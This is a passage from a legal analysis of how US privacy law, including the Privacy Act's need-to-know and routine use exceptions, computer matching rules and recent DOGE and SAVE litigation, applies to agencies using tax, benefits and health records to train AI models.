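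A different group of nine judges agreed that the plaintiffs had standing, meaning that they had suffered the kind of harm that lets someone sue. The government had argued that nobody is harmed when one set of government employees sees data that another set already handles. The judges compared this to a psychiatrist giving a patient's private journal to the office janitor, which harms the patient even though the journal never leaves the building. This is probably the most useful part of the decision for someone who objects to internal training, because it suggests that people can sue over unauthorised access inside an agency without proving a leak.

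In a January filing, the government corrected what it had told the trial judge, according to Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026). It admitted that DOGE had used an unauthorised outside server to share SSA data, and that team members may have agreed to share data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. The appeals judges found this "alarming" but considered only the evidence the trial judge had seen. The case is now back in the trial court. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that the judge has refused to rescind an order allowing the plaintiffs to gather evidence on whether DOGE defied earlier orders.

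### Treasury

The main Treasury case, *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2025), also covered the Department of Education and OPM. The plaintiffs were six military veterans, along with unions and other groups representing federal employees and people with student aid. In March 2025 Judge Deborah Boardman granted an injunction because the government had not adequately explained why DOGE needed the information for its work (Fortune, 2025).

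A three-judge Fourth Circuit panel suspended that injunction in April 2025 and cancelled it in August. The panel doubted that the plaintiffs had standing and wrote that it "appears difficult" to show that the need-to-know exception did not apply, given the "broad and open-ended" responsibilities of DOGE's staff. Judge King dissented, describing DOGE's access as "sudden, unfettered, unprecedented, and apparently unnecessary" (quoted in Education Week, 2025).

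The panel's remark is the best authority in these cases for an agency that wants to give an AI team unrestricted access to its records, because it implies that a vague assignment creates a broad need. That seems backwards, since an agency could then satisfy the exception by declining to say what its staff are for, and the word "need" would limit very little. Still, the remark has survived. When the full court decided the Social Security case, it rejected the panel's reasoning on standing and on how to estimate a plaintiff's chances, but did not mention need to know. *4th Circ. Won't Rehear Spat Over DOGE's Agency Data Access* (Harrison, 2026) reported later that month that the court would not reconsider the panel's decision. However, the remark is a doubt expressed at a preliminary stage, not a final ruling on what the exception means.

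Judges ruled differently in other Treasury cases. A New York judge limited DOGE's access to Treasury data in February 2025, and an appeal over a modified version of that order was pending in September. A judge in Washington refused an injunction in March 2025 because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. A separate suit concerned the Internal Revenue Service, whose tax data also have their own confidentiality law.

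### The Office of Personnel Management

Of these three disputes, the OPM case produced the most detailed evidence about need, and it is the only one in which a court has finally decided whether the access was lawful. OPM's systems hold Social Security numbers, health and banking information and family details for tens of millions of current, former and aspiring federal workers. Two unions and several individuals sued in New York on 11 February 2025.

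Judge Denise Cote granted a preliminary injunction that June. According to her opinion, OPM's leadership began demanding access for DOGE's staff on the evening of the President's inauguration. A week later the acting director asked for administrative access for five engineers, including the power to read and change code. He wrote that OPM did not yet intend to change anything but "might need to move quickly" later. In February the chief information officer wrote that the engineers had never needed access to two of the systems, which held personnel files. By early March most of the people with access to the systems had not logged in to them.

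At the hearing the same officer testified that DOGE's staff "may have a need to use those permissions". Cote held that a possible future need is not a need under the Act. She also pointed out that waiting would have caused OPM very little trouble, since its staff could grant urgent access within minutes.

The government's main explanation was that DOGE was modernising OPM's technology. Cote called modernisation "entirely laudable" but found that it does not necessarily require personal data. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at OPM, testified that he had worked on similar projects at two other departments and never saw the personal data in their systems. Developers there tested changes without real data, and a few authorised administrators handled any request for confidential information. The government later said that some of the staff were also adding pop-up reminders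 of a hiring freeze to the recruitment system. Cote accepted that this partly explained three people's access to that system, but not their administrative powers or anyone's access to the other systems.

She also doubted that everyone involved worked for OPM. One engineer had an OPM appointment, a post at the SSA and assignments to three other bodies, and probably took direction from DOGE. If so, giving that engineer access was unlawful regardless of need.

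On 20 October 2026 Cote ruled in a final judgment that OPM had violated two provisions of the Privacy Act, the ban on disclosure and the duty to keep records secure and confidential. The plaintiffs won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action, because the Privacy Act does not provide for injunctions against disclosure. According to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026), the government defeated one further claim, that DOGE itself had exceeded its legal powers.

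The judgment went further on need than the 2025 opinion. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports that Cote found the government had never explained why DOGE's modernisation required personal data when earlier modernisation had not. She also found no support in the record for the claim that modernisation had prompted OPM to give "sweeping and expedited access to a score of DOGE Agents".

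The security violation concerned how OPM gave access. SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026) describes 20 people with administrative permissions who had not completed the required privacy training. OPM had also ignored the principle of least privilege, under which people get only the access their task requires. In the 2025 opinion, Cote found that only four of the DOGE group had completed that training before receiving access.

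The government asked the court to order nothing further. It argued that the people given access were OPM employees, that no DOGE agent could still see the plaintiffs' records, and that OPM had found no evidence of anyone extracting or improperly sharing them. Cote was not persuaded that the dispute was over. DOGE's temporary organisation had closed in July 2026, but the executive order provided for other DOGE work to continue, and OPM's new procedures seemed to her to be prompted more by the court's deadlines than by any real change of behaviour.

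By late October Cote had not decided on a remedy. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, writes that OPM should still clean up the "cybersecurity mess" it created. Trujillo is a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the plaintiffs, who have asked for any extracted data to be deleted. In an April motion, EFF (2026) also asked the court to stop OPM from disclosing records to its own employees on the basis of a "need to be prepared" for future events.

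### Applying the rulings to a training team

The OPM judgment comes from one trial judge, so it does not bind other courts, and the facts were unusually bad for the government. If the SSA named six of its own engineers, trained them in privacy rules, and let them read but not alter the claims they need for an urgency model, it would be in a much stronger position than OPM was in January 2025. It would not need a memorandum for each engineer, since Judge Cote did not read the Act as requiring one.

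Her reasoning counts more strongly against an agency that gathers records first and decides what to train later. Letting engineers open a store of tax, benefits or health records in case they need them for a future model looks very much like giving staff access they "may" need. The same objection applies to pre-training a general-purpose model if the agency's only reason for including the claims is that they might be useful.

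The evidence about modernisation applies less clearly to training a model. Developers can test a payments system on invented data because the system will work the same way with real data. A model learns its behaviour from the data, so one trained on invented claims might sort real ones badly. An agency with a task-specific model can therefore say that the work is impossible without real records, which OPM could not say. The agency might not even need that argument if the judge followed the Fourth Circuit panel and the agency had given its AI team a broad enough assignment.

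An agency could also arrange the work so that the need-to-know requirement hardly matters. The administrators who already run the SSA's case database could load disability claims into a locked system, and the AI engineers could write the training code and see only the error figures. The administrators would still need a reason connected with their duties, but looking after the data is already their job. The SSA could then train even a general-purpose model on millions of claims without showing them to anyone new, and objectors would have to rely mainly on the much weaker duty to keep only relevant and necessary information.

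## Giving US agency records to outside AI developers

An agency that sends records to an AI company cannot rely on the Privacy Act's need-to-know exception, which covers only the agency's own employees. It could ask each person for written consent, but that is rarely practical for millions of old benefit claims. Many of the Act's other exceptions are for particular recipients, such as the Census Bureau. The routine use exception fits an AI company best, because the agency writes its own routine uses.

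Barnes and Bernstein (2026), in *The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974*, explain that a routine use, despite its name, is a disclosure to someone outside the agency rather than an everyday task within it. Such a disclosure must be compatible with the purpose of collection, so the agency has to consider why people supplied the information.

### How an agency creates a routine use

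The agency first publishes a SORN in the Federal Register describing who will receive the records and for what purpose. It also reports the change to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and to committees in both houses of Congress. It then has to wait at least 30 days, during which anyone can comment.

The agency must consider the comments but does not have to answer them or explain why it rejected them. A routine use for AI training could take effect unchanged despite thousands of objections. According to Barnes and Bernstein, the agency also does not have to contact people whose records it already holds.

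Publishing a routine use does not make every disclosure under it lawful, because the agency must still decide each time whether the disclosure is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the records. It must also log the date, purpose and recipient of each disclosure, and show people the entries about their own records if they ask. A claimant could therefore find out that the SSA had sent their claim to an AI company, but the SSA does not have to log access by its own engineers.

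Courts hold agencies to the wording of their published routine uses. The Department of Justice's overview of the Act's case law describes a 1987 case in which the Veterans Administration wrote to a state's bar examiners about a possible fraud. Its routine use covered disclosures that a state agency had requested, and nobody had requested this one, so the exception did not apply. In 1984 another court struck down an FBI routine use for disclosures "during appropriate legal proceedings" because it was so vague that it could cover any legal proceeding. But when the meaning of a routine use is disputed, courts generally defer to the agency's interpretation.

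### The strict and loose readings of "compatible"

The Act does not define "compatible". The leading case is *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. Britt was a Marine Corps reservist who also worked as a special agent for the Immigration and Naturalization Service. Naval investigators looking into a possible crime gave their records on him to this civilian employer.

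The court held that the disclosure was not compatible with the purpose of collection. The Navy had gathered the information for a criminal investigation, while the employer could use it only to judge whether Britt was suitable for his job. The court required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the agency's purposes in collecting and disclosing the information, so the records' relevance to the recipient was not enough. This is a problem for AI developers, because the obvious reason to give them records is that they would find them useful.

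The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, took a similar view of compatibility in *Swenson v. U.S. Postal Service* later in 1989. Earlier that year it had decided *Covert v. Harrington*, about questionnaires that people filled in to get security clearances from the Department of Energy. The department's inspector general obtained the questionnaires for a fraud investigation and passed them to prosecutors. The trial judge found the disclosure to prosecutors incompatible with the questionnaires' original purpose, security clearance, which still applied even though the inspector general had obtained them for an investigation. By the same logic, the SSA could not move old claims to an internal AI team and then argue that it held them for AI development.

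The appeals court upheld the result in *Covert* for a different reason. The department had not mentioned the routine use on the questionnaires, so it could not rely on that use later. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, endorsed this rule in 1993. The rule could prevent agencies from using most of their older records, because the forms people filled in to claim disability benefits in 2009, for example, did not mention AI training. An agency can publish a new routine use without telling these people, as Barnes and Bernstein say, but in these two circuits it may be unable to apply that use to their claims.

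An agency could respond by citing *Stafford v. SSA*, a 2006 ruling by a California trial judge. The judge accepted general references to the Federal Register as sufficient notice and said an agency need not list every variation of a routine use. However, a claimant who followed such a reference in 2009 would have found nothing about training AI, so *Stafford* probably does not help much with a use the agency thought of years later.

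The looser reading of compatibility comes from the same 1993 D.C. Circuit decision, in which a union had asked the Postal Service for employee information. The court observed that, in ordinary usage, a disclosure is compatible if it "would not actually frustrate the purposes" for which the agency gathered the information. It acknowledged that the Third and Ninth Circuits required a much closer connection and limited its own holding to collective bargaining. One judge, writing separately, did not think the meaning of "compatible" should depend on who receives the records.

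A trial judge in Washington, D.C. applied the stricter test outside the labour context in 2001. In *Ames v. Department of Homeland Security* (2017), the D.C. Circuit noted that it had still not settled what "compatible" means. This uncertainty matters nationwide because anyone with a wrongful-disclosure claim can sue in Washington. Claimants can also sue where they live, and those in California or New Jersey would probably have a better chance of winning in their local federal courts.

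### What agencies publish in practice

Agencies use broader categories than *Britt* suggests. In 1987 OMB advised that compatible uses include those functionally equivalent to the original purpose and others that are "necessary and proper". Barnes and Bernstein describe three categories. A use can be directly connected to the programme, as when an agency gives employee data to a payroll contractor. It can be needed to protect the programme's integrity, as when Medicare sends records to prosecutors in a fraud case. Finally, Congress may have required the disclosure in a later law, which then substitutes for compatibility.

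None of these categories easily covers a company that wants to use claims records to improve its own general-purpose model. Congress could change that by passing a law that requires the disclosure. Without such a law, the agency would have to argue that the model is necessary to run its benefits programme.

Some published routine uses seem to go beyond even these categories. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a February 2026 report on Privacy Act reform from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, gives an example from October 2025. The Department of Transportation runs a system in which consumers report possible safety violations by trucking and bus companies. The system's routine uses include giving records to foreign governments for counter-terrorism.

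The same report describes a routine use that the White House wrote for many agencies at once. A March 2025 executive order directed agencies to let the Treasury receive records to find and prevent fraud and improper payments, and OMB supplied the wording that August. The wording allows agencies to disclose whatever is "relevant to review payment and award eligibility". The Third Circuit rejected relevance to the recipient as a standard in *Britt*, although the permitted purpose here is fairly narrow.

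Neither of these routine uses mentions AI development. The Treasury might still argue that training a model to spot improper payments is a way of "identifying" them. An AI company could not use the same wording to obtain the records for itself, because the wording permits disclosure only to the Treasury.

The Department of Justice reports that courts have generally approved disclosures that advance an investigation or help an agency fulfil its mission. An agency could cite these rulings to justify sharing records for AI training, but most of them concerned a file about one person, such as a suspect, a job applicant or someone suing the government. The recipient wanted information about that person, whereas an AI developer wants millions of files and has no interest in any particular person. Sharing records for training might therefore seem less intrusive, but it is also harder to connect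 to the reason each person gave the information.

### When a vendor counts as part of the agency

If an agency hires an AI company to operate a system of records on its behalf to accomplish "an agency function", the agency must apply the Privacy Act's requirements to that system. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) quotes this contractor provision. The federal procurement rules, in *24.102 General*, extend it to contracts for designing or developing such a system.

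The provision treats the vendor's staff as agency employees only for the Act's criminal penalties. It does not say that they are employees under the need-to-know exception. A cautious agency therefore publishes a routine use for its contractors. *How to Review a Privacy Act System of Records Notice* (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026) lists this among the common types of routine use.

Whether the Privacy Act's contractor provision applies to AI training depends on what the vendor does. If a vendor hosts the Social Security Administration's (SSA's) claims database, where caseworkers look people up by name, it is operating a system of records and the Act's requirements apply. If the vendor receives only a bulk training file, which is probably not a system of records, it could argue that the provision does not cover its work, even though it holds the same medical histories. The SSA would then have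 to impose equivalent duties through the contract.

The agency-function requirement excludes work on a vendor's own products. Building a model that sorts disability claims for the SSA is an agency function, but using those claims to improve a chatbot the vendor sells to law firms is not. Barnes and Bernstein point out that the Act's protections generally no longer cover records once an independent company holds them.

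### Testing a routine use for "training AI models"

Suppose the SSA publishes a routine use that allows it to disclose disability claims "to developers of artificial intelligence, for training AI models". The claims still include names, so the Privacy Act applies.

The wording is probably too vague. It specifies a type of recipient and a purpose, but almost any technology company could qualify, and people could use the resulting model for almost anything. In *Britt*, the Third Circuit suggested that even "federal regulatory agencies with investigative units" was too broad a description to give people adequate notice. Barnes and Bernstein also advise that a routine use should specify which parts of a record the agency will disclose if it won't disclose the whole record.

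Even if a court accepted the wording, the routine use would almost certainly fail the strict test. The SSA collected the claims to decide who should receive disability benefits, and a general-purpose model has no particular connection with that purpose. The claims could help a developer teach the model how people describe illness, but that only shows they are relevant to the developer.

Under the loose reading, the SSA can reasonably argue that disclosing the records does not frustrate the purpose of collecting them, because the agency can still decide claims. Opponents could reply that people will leave out embarrassing symptoms if they expect an AI company to receive them, and that the SSA will then make worse decisions. This is plausible, but a court would want evidence, and many claimants need the money too much to hold anything back.

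The SSA's own rules might be a greater obstacle. In *Stafford*, the judge relied on SSA regulations that generally treat a use as compatible if it relates to eligibility for needs-based income support or related medical benefits. The judge therefore held that the SSA should not have given a child abuse suspect's precise diagnosis to California's child protection service. Training a commercial chatbot is very unlikely to be a compatible purpose if protecting a child was not.

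The SSA could write a narrower routine use that allows disclosure of medical evidence and work histories to a company it has hired, solely to train a model that identifies urgent disability claims. The purposes of collection and disclosure would then align, because both concern deciding claims. Such a routine use would easily satisfy the loose reading and probably the strict one too.

The notice rule in *Covert* might still make it hard for the SSA to use old claims. The agency could add the new use to its forms and train only on claims filed afterwards, but collecting enough of them might take years, especially for rare conditions. It would also need to stop the company from building the finished model into other products. The routine use permits disclosure for one purpose, but if the weights contain no Privacy Act records, the contract may be the only restriction on reuse.

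### What the agency can permit by contract

OMB's main rules on buying AI are in memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025. OMB told agencies to include in their contracts a permanent ban on using non-public agency data to further train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The ban covers what agency staff enter into a system and what the system produces. If an SSA caseworker pastes a claim into a vendor's chatbot and asks for a summary, the vendor may not use the claim or the summary to improve its commercial model unless the SSA agrees.

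The agency's agreement removes the contractual obstacle. That may be all the vendor needs for material that contains no personal records, such as internal manuals. But the agency's agreement does not replace the consent that the Privacy Act requires from the person the record is about. To let a vendor train a commercial model on identifiable claims without that consent, the SSA would need an exception that covers this purpose. A routine use for contractors who help run the benefits programme would not be enough, because the vendor would be working on its own product.

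The ban also does not cover a vendor that fine-tunes a model for the SSA alone, because that model is not publicly or commercially available. This exclusion seems sensible, since agencies need to buy such models, but the Privacy Act still applies to the disclosure of records to the vendor. If a vendor breaks the ban, the agency can enforce the contract, but claimants usually cannot because they are not parties to it.

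*Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes the memorandum's other privacy requirements. Agencies must adopt policies and contract terms that ensure compliance with privacy law whenever they buy AI to handle personal information or a contractor uses AI to do so. They must also involve their senior privacy official from the planning stage. These requirements depend on existing law, so they do not resolve what "compatible" means.

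### Gaps in federal guidance

GAO convened twelve experts in January 2025 to discuss privacy and AI. They warned that routine uses could allow agencies to use data in AI more extensively than intended, partly because the agencies and OMB often decide what counts as a routine use. They were also concerned about secondary use, such as taking health data collected for patient care and using it to train a model for another purpose.

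GAO then compared OMB's guidance with ten of the challenges the experts had identified. It found that, as of January 2026, OMB had fully addressed two and partly addressed the other eight. The two fully addressed were the need for skilled staff and the difficulty of using AI on a large scale with privacy protections. OMB had not specified which privacy risks agencies should consider when they update their policies, or explained how agencies should store data so that they can separate the sensitive parts. Agencies that develop AI internally also lacked clear government-wide privacy rules for that work.

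One of these gaps concerns testing. If an agency cannot examine a vendor's model directly, another OMB memorandum allows it to give the vendor evaluation data and look at the results. GAO found no specific advice on how to avoid exposing sensitive data during such tests. An agency might therefore refuse to let a vendor train on its disability claims but give it some of the same claims to test the model. That is still a disclosure, and the vendor may be able to keep a copy.

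GAO recommended that OMB address the risks and challenges through new guidance or by helping agencies share information. OMB did not comment on the draft. The report is good evidence of what OMB's existing guidance omits, but it does not show how often agencies misuse records in AI, because GAO assessed only OMB.

### Trahan's proposal to abolish routine uses

Even with better guidance, agencies could still write their own routine uses. A report from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposes abolishing both the routine use and need-to-know exceptions. Agencies could then use personal data only for purposes that Congress had authorised by statute, or under exceptions that Congress had listed. The President could no longer add purposes by executive order. Congress would keep common routine uses that have proved useful, such as sharing data to respond to a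 security breach.

According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, an agency can define a routine use so broadly that compatibility becomes "a mere procedural hurdle". This is somewhat overstated, since courts do sometimes reject routine uses, as in *Britt* and the FBI case. But the people who brought those challenges knew that an agency had disclosed their records. Benefit claimants may not find out, because agencies announce routine uses in the Federal Register, which few claimants read.

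The proposal draws on a 1977 report by the Privacy Protection Study Commission, which Congress had created in the Privacy Act. The commission objected that the compatibility test considered only the agency's point of view. It wanted to add a test of whether a disclosure was consistent with the conditions or reasonable expectations under which the person had provided the information. This added test is close to the HEW committee's original idea from 1973, and training a commercial model on old disability claims would probably fail it.

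Trahan's office uses a somewhat different idea of consistency, which would allow purposes that follow reasonably from a statute as well as those the statute states. It suggests a "consistency test" to check an agency's claim that a purpose is implied. If Congress told the SSA to speed up disability decisions, a model that sorts claims could be consistent with that statute even if no claimant had expected it. A general-purpose commercial model would be much harder to justify.

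The new rules would apply both inside and outside an agency, so the SSA could not avoid them by training the model itself. Agencies would lose some flexibility, because one with a useful new project might have to wait for Congress to act. The office accepts that this is a high barrier but argues that agencies have misused the current exceptions for decades.

The proposal would also relax the law by no longer requiring agencies to get consent by default for low-risk processing. Congress would rank purposes by their risk of harm, and high-risk processing could require a person's express consent. If Congress ranked training a claims-sorting model as low-risk, the SSA could send claims to a vendor for that purpose without asking the claimants or publishing a routine use.

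## Computer matching law and combined training sets

A federal agency that wants another agency's records for training usually needs a routine use, as a company would. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 adds rules if the agencies compare their records by computer to check who is entitled to benefits. Those rules cover a training set that combines tax, benefits and health records only if the set serves certain purposes.

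### From Project Match to the 1988 Act

In 1977, four years after its own advisory committee had recommended purpose limitation, HEW began Project Match. The department compared state welfare rolls with the payroll records of federal employees and members of the armed forces to find people who drew a government salary and also claimed welfare they were not entitled to. The Civil Service Commission, which then managed the federal workforce, held the civilian records. Its lawyers objected that employees had not supplied this information to help detect welfare fraud, but the Commission eventually released the records as a routine use.

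Other agencies followed, and matching was common by the early 1980s. An investigator normally has some reason to suspect a person before searching their records, whereas matching searches everyone's records to find suspects. Many of the people it finds have done nothing wrong. A low-paid clerk with several children may have qualified for welfare, and a mistyped Social Security number can point to a stranger. The Privacy Act did not specifically require agencies to check a match before stopping someone's payments. In 1988 Congress let matching continue but added safeguards before and after the comparison.

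### What counts as a matching program

*Records maintained on individuals*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the Privacy Act, defines a matching program as a computerised comparison of at least two automated systems of records, or of one such system with non-federal records, such as a state's list of Medicaid patients. The purpose of the comparison must be either to check whether people qualify for a federal benefit programme or are complying with its rules, or to recover overpayments and debts under such a programme.

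A federal benefit programme is any programme that the federal government runs or funds to give individuals cash or in-kind help through payments, grants, loans or loan guarantees. This includes disability insurance but not ordinary income tax collection. The people being checked can be applicants, recipients or service providers, such as doctors who bill Medicare.

Any comparison of federal personnel or payroll systems, with each other or with non-federal records, is a matching program regardless of its purpose, unless an exclusion applies. Project Match would qualify today on two grounds, because it checked welfare eligibility and compared federal payrolls with state records.

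The Act excludes ten kinds of match. Several could matter for AI, including matches that produce aggregate statistics, support research, or use tax information for tax administration. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could rely on the tax exclusion to link tax records and train a model that selects returns for audit, but the exclusion would not cover a model that decides disability claims.

### What the agencies must do

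Before an agency discloses records for a matching program, it must sign a written agreement with the receiving agency. The agreement must state the purpose and legal authority, list each data element, estimate the number of records and the savings, and give start and completion dates. It must also restrict copying and redisclosure. A contractor that receives records on an agency's behalf counts as a recipient agency, so an agency cannot avoid these rules by hiring an AI company to do the comparison.

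Each agency's Data Integrity Board must approve the agreement. The board consists of senior officials, including the inspector general if the agency has one. It normally needs a cost-benefit analysis showing that the match is likely to be worthwhile. If a board refuses, a party to the agreement can appeal to OMB. Congress receives a copy 30 days before the agreement takes effect, and the public can request one. The agreement lasts at most 18 months, but the board can renew it for up to a year if the program has not changed.

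When people apply for benefits, the agency must tell them that it may verify their information through matching. If a match turns up information against them, the agency must verify it independently before cutting or stopping a benefit. For example, if a match suggests that a claimant has an undeclared bank account, the agency must confirm how much money is in it, whether the claimant can use that money, and when they had it. It must then send the claimant its findings and usually wait 30 days for a response. A board can waive the verification, though not the notice, for reliable information about the benefits another agency pays. An agency can also act sooner to protect public health or safety.

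These terms suit a comparison with a definite end better than training. The agreement must provide for the return or destruction of the records, but an agency may use a model for many years. The SSA could probably keep a model's weights if they identified nobody, but keeping the linked training set for a possible new version would be harder to justify.

An approved agreement also does not give an agency the legal authority to share records. Congress specified in the 1988 Act that nothing in it authorises a "national data bank" that merges or links information from other agencies' systems of records. Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, a trial court ruling, traces the fear of such a data bank to the 1960s, when a proposal for a central federal data centre caused a public outcry. A combined training set that still includes names looks very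 much like one. The clause does not forbid such a data bank, but the agency must find its authority outside the Act.

### Joining tax, benefits and health files

Suppose the SSA trains a model on its disability claims combined with tax returns from the IRS and Medicare bills from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Section 6103 restricts what the IRS can share, but assume for now that it allows this disclosure.

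If software uses Social Security numbers to link each claim to the same person's tax return and medical bills, it is making a computerised comparison of systems of records. Deleting the numbers afterwards does not undo the comparison. If engineers put all the files into one collection without linking them, there is probably no comparison. Software that removes duplicate pages does compare documents across the collection, but a court would probably not call that a match, because the software looks for repeated text, not for facts about the same person.

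Linking records triggers the Act's matching rules only if the purpose is on the Act's list. If the SSA links records to train a general-purpose model that drafts letters and summarises files, it is not checking anyone's eligibility or recovering money, so it needs no matching agreement or board approval. This is true even though the training set may contain far more about each person than an ordinary match would. A board may review matching activities that fall outside the definition, but it does not have to.

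A model that identifies claimants who no longer qualify is different, because the definition covers any comparison made "for the purpose of" verifying eligibility, and it is hard to see what other purpose this training set would have. The SSA could argue that training only uses old cases to build a tool, and that nobody's eligibility is verified until the tool is used, but the purpose would still seem to be verification.

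Oddly, the SSA would need an agreement and a cost-benefit analysis for a narrow model whose purpose it can explain, but not for a general-purpose model trained on the same linked records. A vague purpose therefore helps the agency here, although it weakens an agency's case under the need-to-know exception. Congress probably wrote the law this way because it was mainly worried about people losing benefits through bad matches. However, if the SSA lists eligibility checks among the model's intended uses, the linking probably becomes a matching program, since the definition does not require the listed purpose to be the only one.

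For the narrow model, the SSA might invoke the exclusion for statistics, which covers matches that produce aggregate data without personal identifiers, such as the average income of claimants in each state. A linked training set has a separate entry for each person, so it is not itself aggregate data. The SSA could reply that the set is only a step towards the weights, which are aggregate numbers. That argument is more plausible for a small scoring model than for a language model that might repeat passages from individual claims.

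The research exclusion is more promising. It doesn't require anonymous results, but it applies only if the agency may not use the project's "specific data" to make decisions about specific people's rights, benefits or privileges. A team that links the files to study whether a model can predict which claimants will return to work could qualify if the SSA prohibited any use of the data in real cases. The words "may not" suggest that the team needs a binding rule, not just the lack of a current plan to use the data.

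The Act's coverage also depends on which agency holds the records. It excludes matches that use only an agency's own records, unless the agency is seeking to take action against federal personnel. The SSA can therefore link its disability and retirement files without an agreement, even to decide whose benefits to stop. The SSA was part of HHS until 1995, so linking disability claims to Medicare bills might once have counted as an internal match, but it now involves two agencies.

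In 2010, Congress excluded HHS matches concerning potential fraud, waste and abuse from the matching rules. HHS could therefore link Medicare bills with another agency's records to train a fraud model without following those rules, but it would still need a lawful way to obtain the other agency's records.

### When the model scores named claimants

Suppose the SSA trains its return-to-work model as research, and the model performs so well that managers want to use it to decide whose benefits to review. The SSA might argue that the research exclusion still covers the original linking because it is now using the model, not the project's data. This argument is weaker for claimants whose records were in the training set, because the weights partly reflect their own linked tax and medical history. The wording of the exclusion does not settle whether the argument succeeds, but an agency that had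 planned this use from the start would struggle to call the project research.

Scoring may also count as matching, depending on the model's inputs. If they include each claimant's latest tax return and Medicare bills as well as the claim, the SSA must link three agencies' records to check whether that person still qualifies, which is a matching program even if the training was not. If the only input is the claim, scoring involves no comparison of records. The 1988 Act has no rule for this second case, in which the SSA could apply patterns learned from millions of tax and health records to every claimant without matching that claimant's own records.

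Where the matching rules apply, the SSA could use a model's score to choose whom to investigate, but it could not stop a claimant's payments on the score alone. A 90 per cent probability of undeclared earnings, for example, gives a caseworker no specific fact to confirm. Before payments stopped, the caseworker would have to identify the employer, the wages and the months worked, and then give the claimant a chance to respond.

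### The order on information silos

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, to make it easier to share and consolidate records within and between agencies, and to change or withdraw guidance that hindered this.

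The order applies only as far as the law allows, so the matching rules remain in force. Its stated aim may make them more likely to apply, because linking records to find improper benefit payments is among the activities Congress listed in 1988. If the SSA cited the order as its reason for building a combined training set, it would have difficulty arguing that the set had nothing to do with eligibility or recovering money. That argument would be easier if the agency were looking for waste in its office equipment purchases, which are not a benefit programme.

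### The SAVE litigation and other case law

Courts have rarely interpreted the matching rules, and none appears to have decided whether building a training set is a matching program. The main recent litigation concerns the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs. Congress created SAVE in 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for public benefits. Officials generally looked up one person at a time, using an immigration number.

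In May 2025, after a separate executive order on elections, DHS connected SAVE to the SSA's records. Users could then search by Social Security number and upload long lists of people, and states began using SAVE to check their voter rolls. For each person, the SSA compares the details with its own files and returns the results to DHS. This matching is much like the linking step in building a training set, although none of the rulings concerns AI.

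The League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, sued in September 2025 with several of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The 1988 Act covers only certain purposes and has many exclusions, so the League's description of it as a ban on comparing data across agencies without telling the public and Congress is too broad. In its *Combined Reply and Opp to DHS Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the League argues that the government had not met the requirements for matching programs.

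On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set aside the enlarged system, holding that it violated the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. Those grounds were enough to decide the case, so she did not rule on the claims under the 1988 Act. The government would have had a reasonable defence to those claims for voter checks, since voter registration is not a federal benefit programme. The defence would be weaker for SAVE checks on people applying for benefits, and DHS already uses computer matching agreements with some of the system's users.

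The classification matters to people whom SAVE wrongly flags. Naturalised citizens do not have to tell the SSA that their status has changed, and the SSA cautioned that its citizenship data might not be current if used for other purposes. In Travis County, Texas, an investigation found that a quarter of the people flagged as non-citizens had already proved their citizenship. DHS tells election officials to ask voters for proof when SAVE does not confirm that they are citizens, whereas the 1988 Act requires the agency to verify the information before it acts. A model trained on the SSA's outdated entries could learn the same errors, and correcting a person's record later would not change the model's weights.

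The government appealed. The Department of Homeland Security's *Motion to Stay Pending Appeal* (2026) argued that the Privacy Act's routine-use exceptions covered the sharing, and that SAVE's users received no SSA data except citizenship status and whether a person had died. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges refused on 4 September to suspend Sooknanan's ruling. They relied on the Social Security Act claim, not the matching rules.

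The majority saw good reasons to think that an agency can disclose a Social Security number by confirming one that somebody else supplied, but it did not decide the point. An objector could apply the same reasoning to a model trained on linked records. If a user guesses that a named claimant has a spinal condition and the model confirms it, the agency may have disclosed the diagnosis. But the argument depends on the model's reliability, since a confirmation reveals little if the model would agree with any guess.

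On 25 September, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's order while the appeal continues, with three justices dissenting. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the majority reasoned that the order prevented the government from making lawful individual checks before the midterm elections. The dissenting justices objected that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens whose registrations states might cancel. The government said that SAVE had by then checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential non-citizens.

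The Supreme Court's order lets DHS run the enlarged system for now. In a separate Florida case, several states had reached a settlement with DHS that guaranteed them access to the new functions. A judge enforced that settlement in July, and an appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit.

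## US confidentiality laws for tax, benefits and health records

Congress has passed separate confidentiality laws for many of the tax, benefits and health records that federal and state agencies hold. These laws apply in addition to any general privacy law and are often stricter than the Privacy Act. Some also protect more people. An immigrant without legal status has no rights under the Privacy Act, but their tax return is as confidential as a citizen's.

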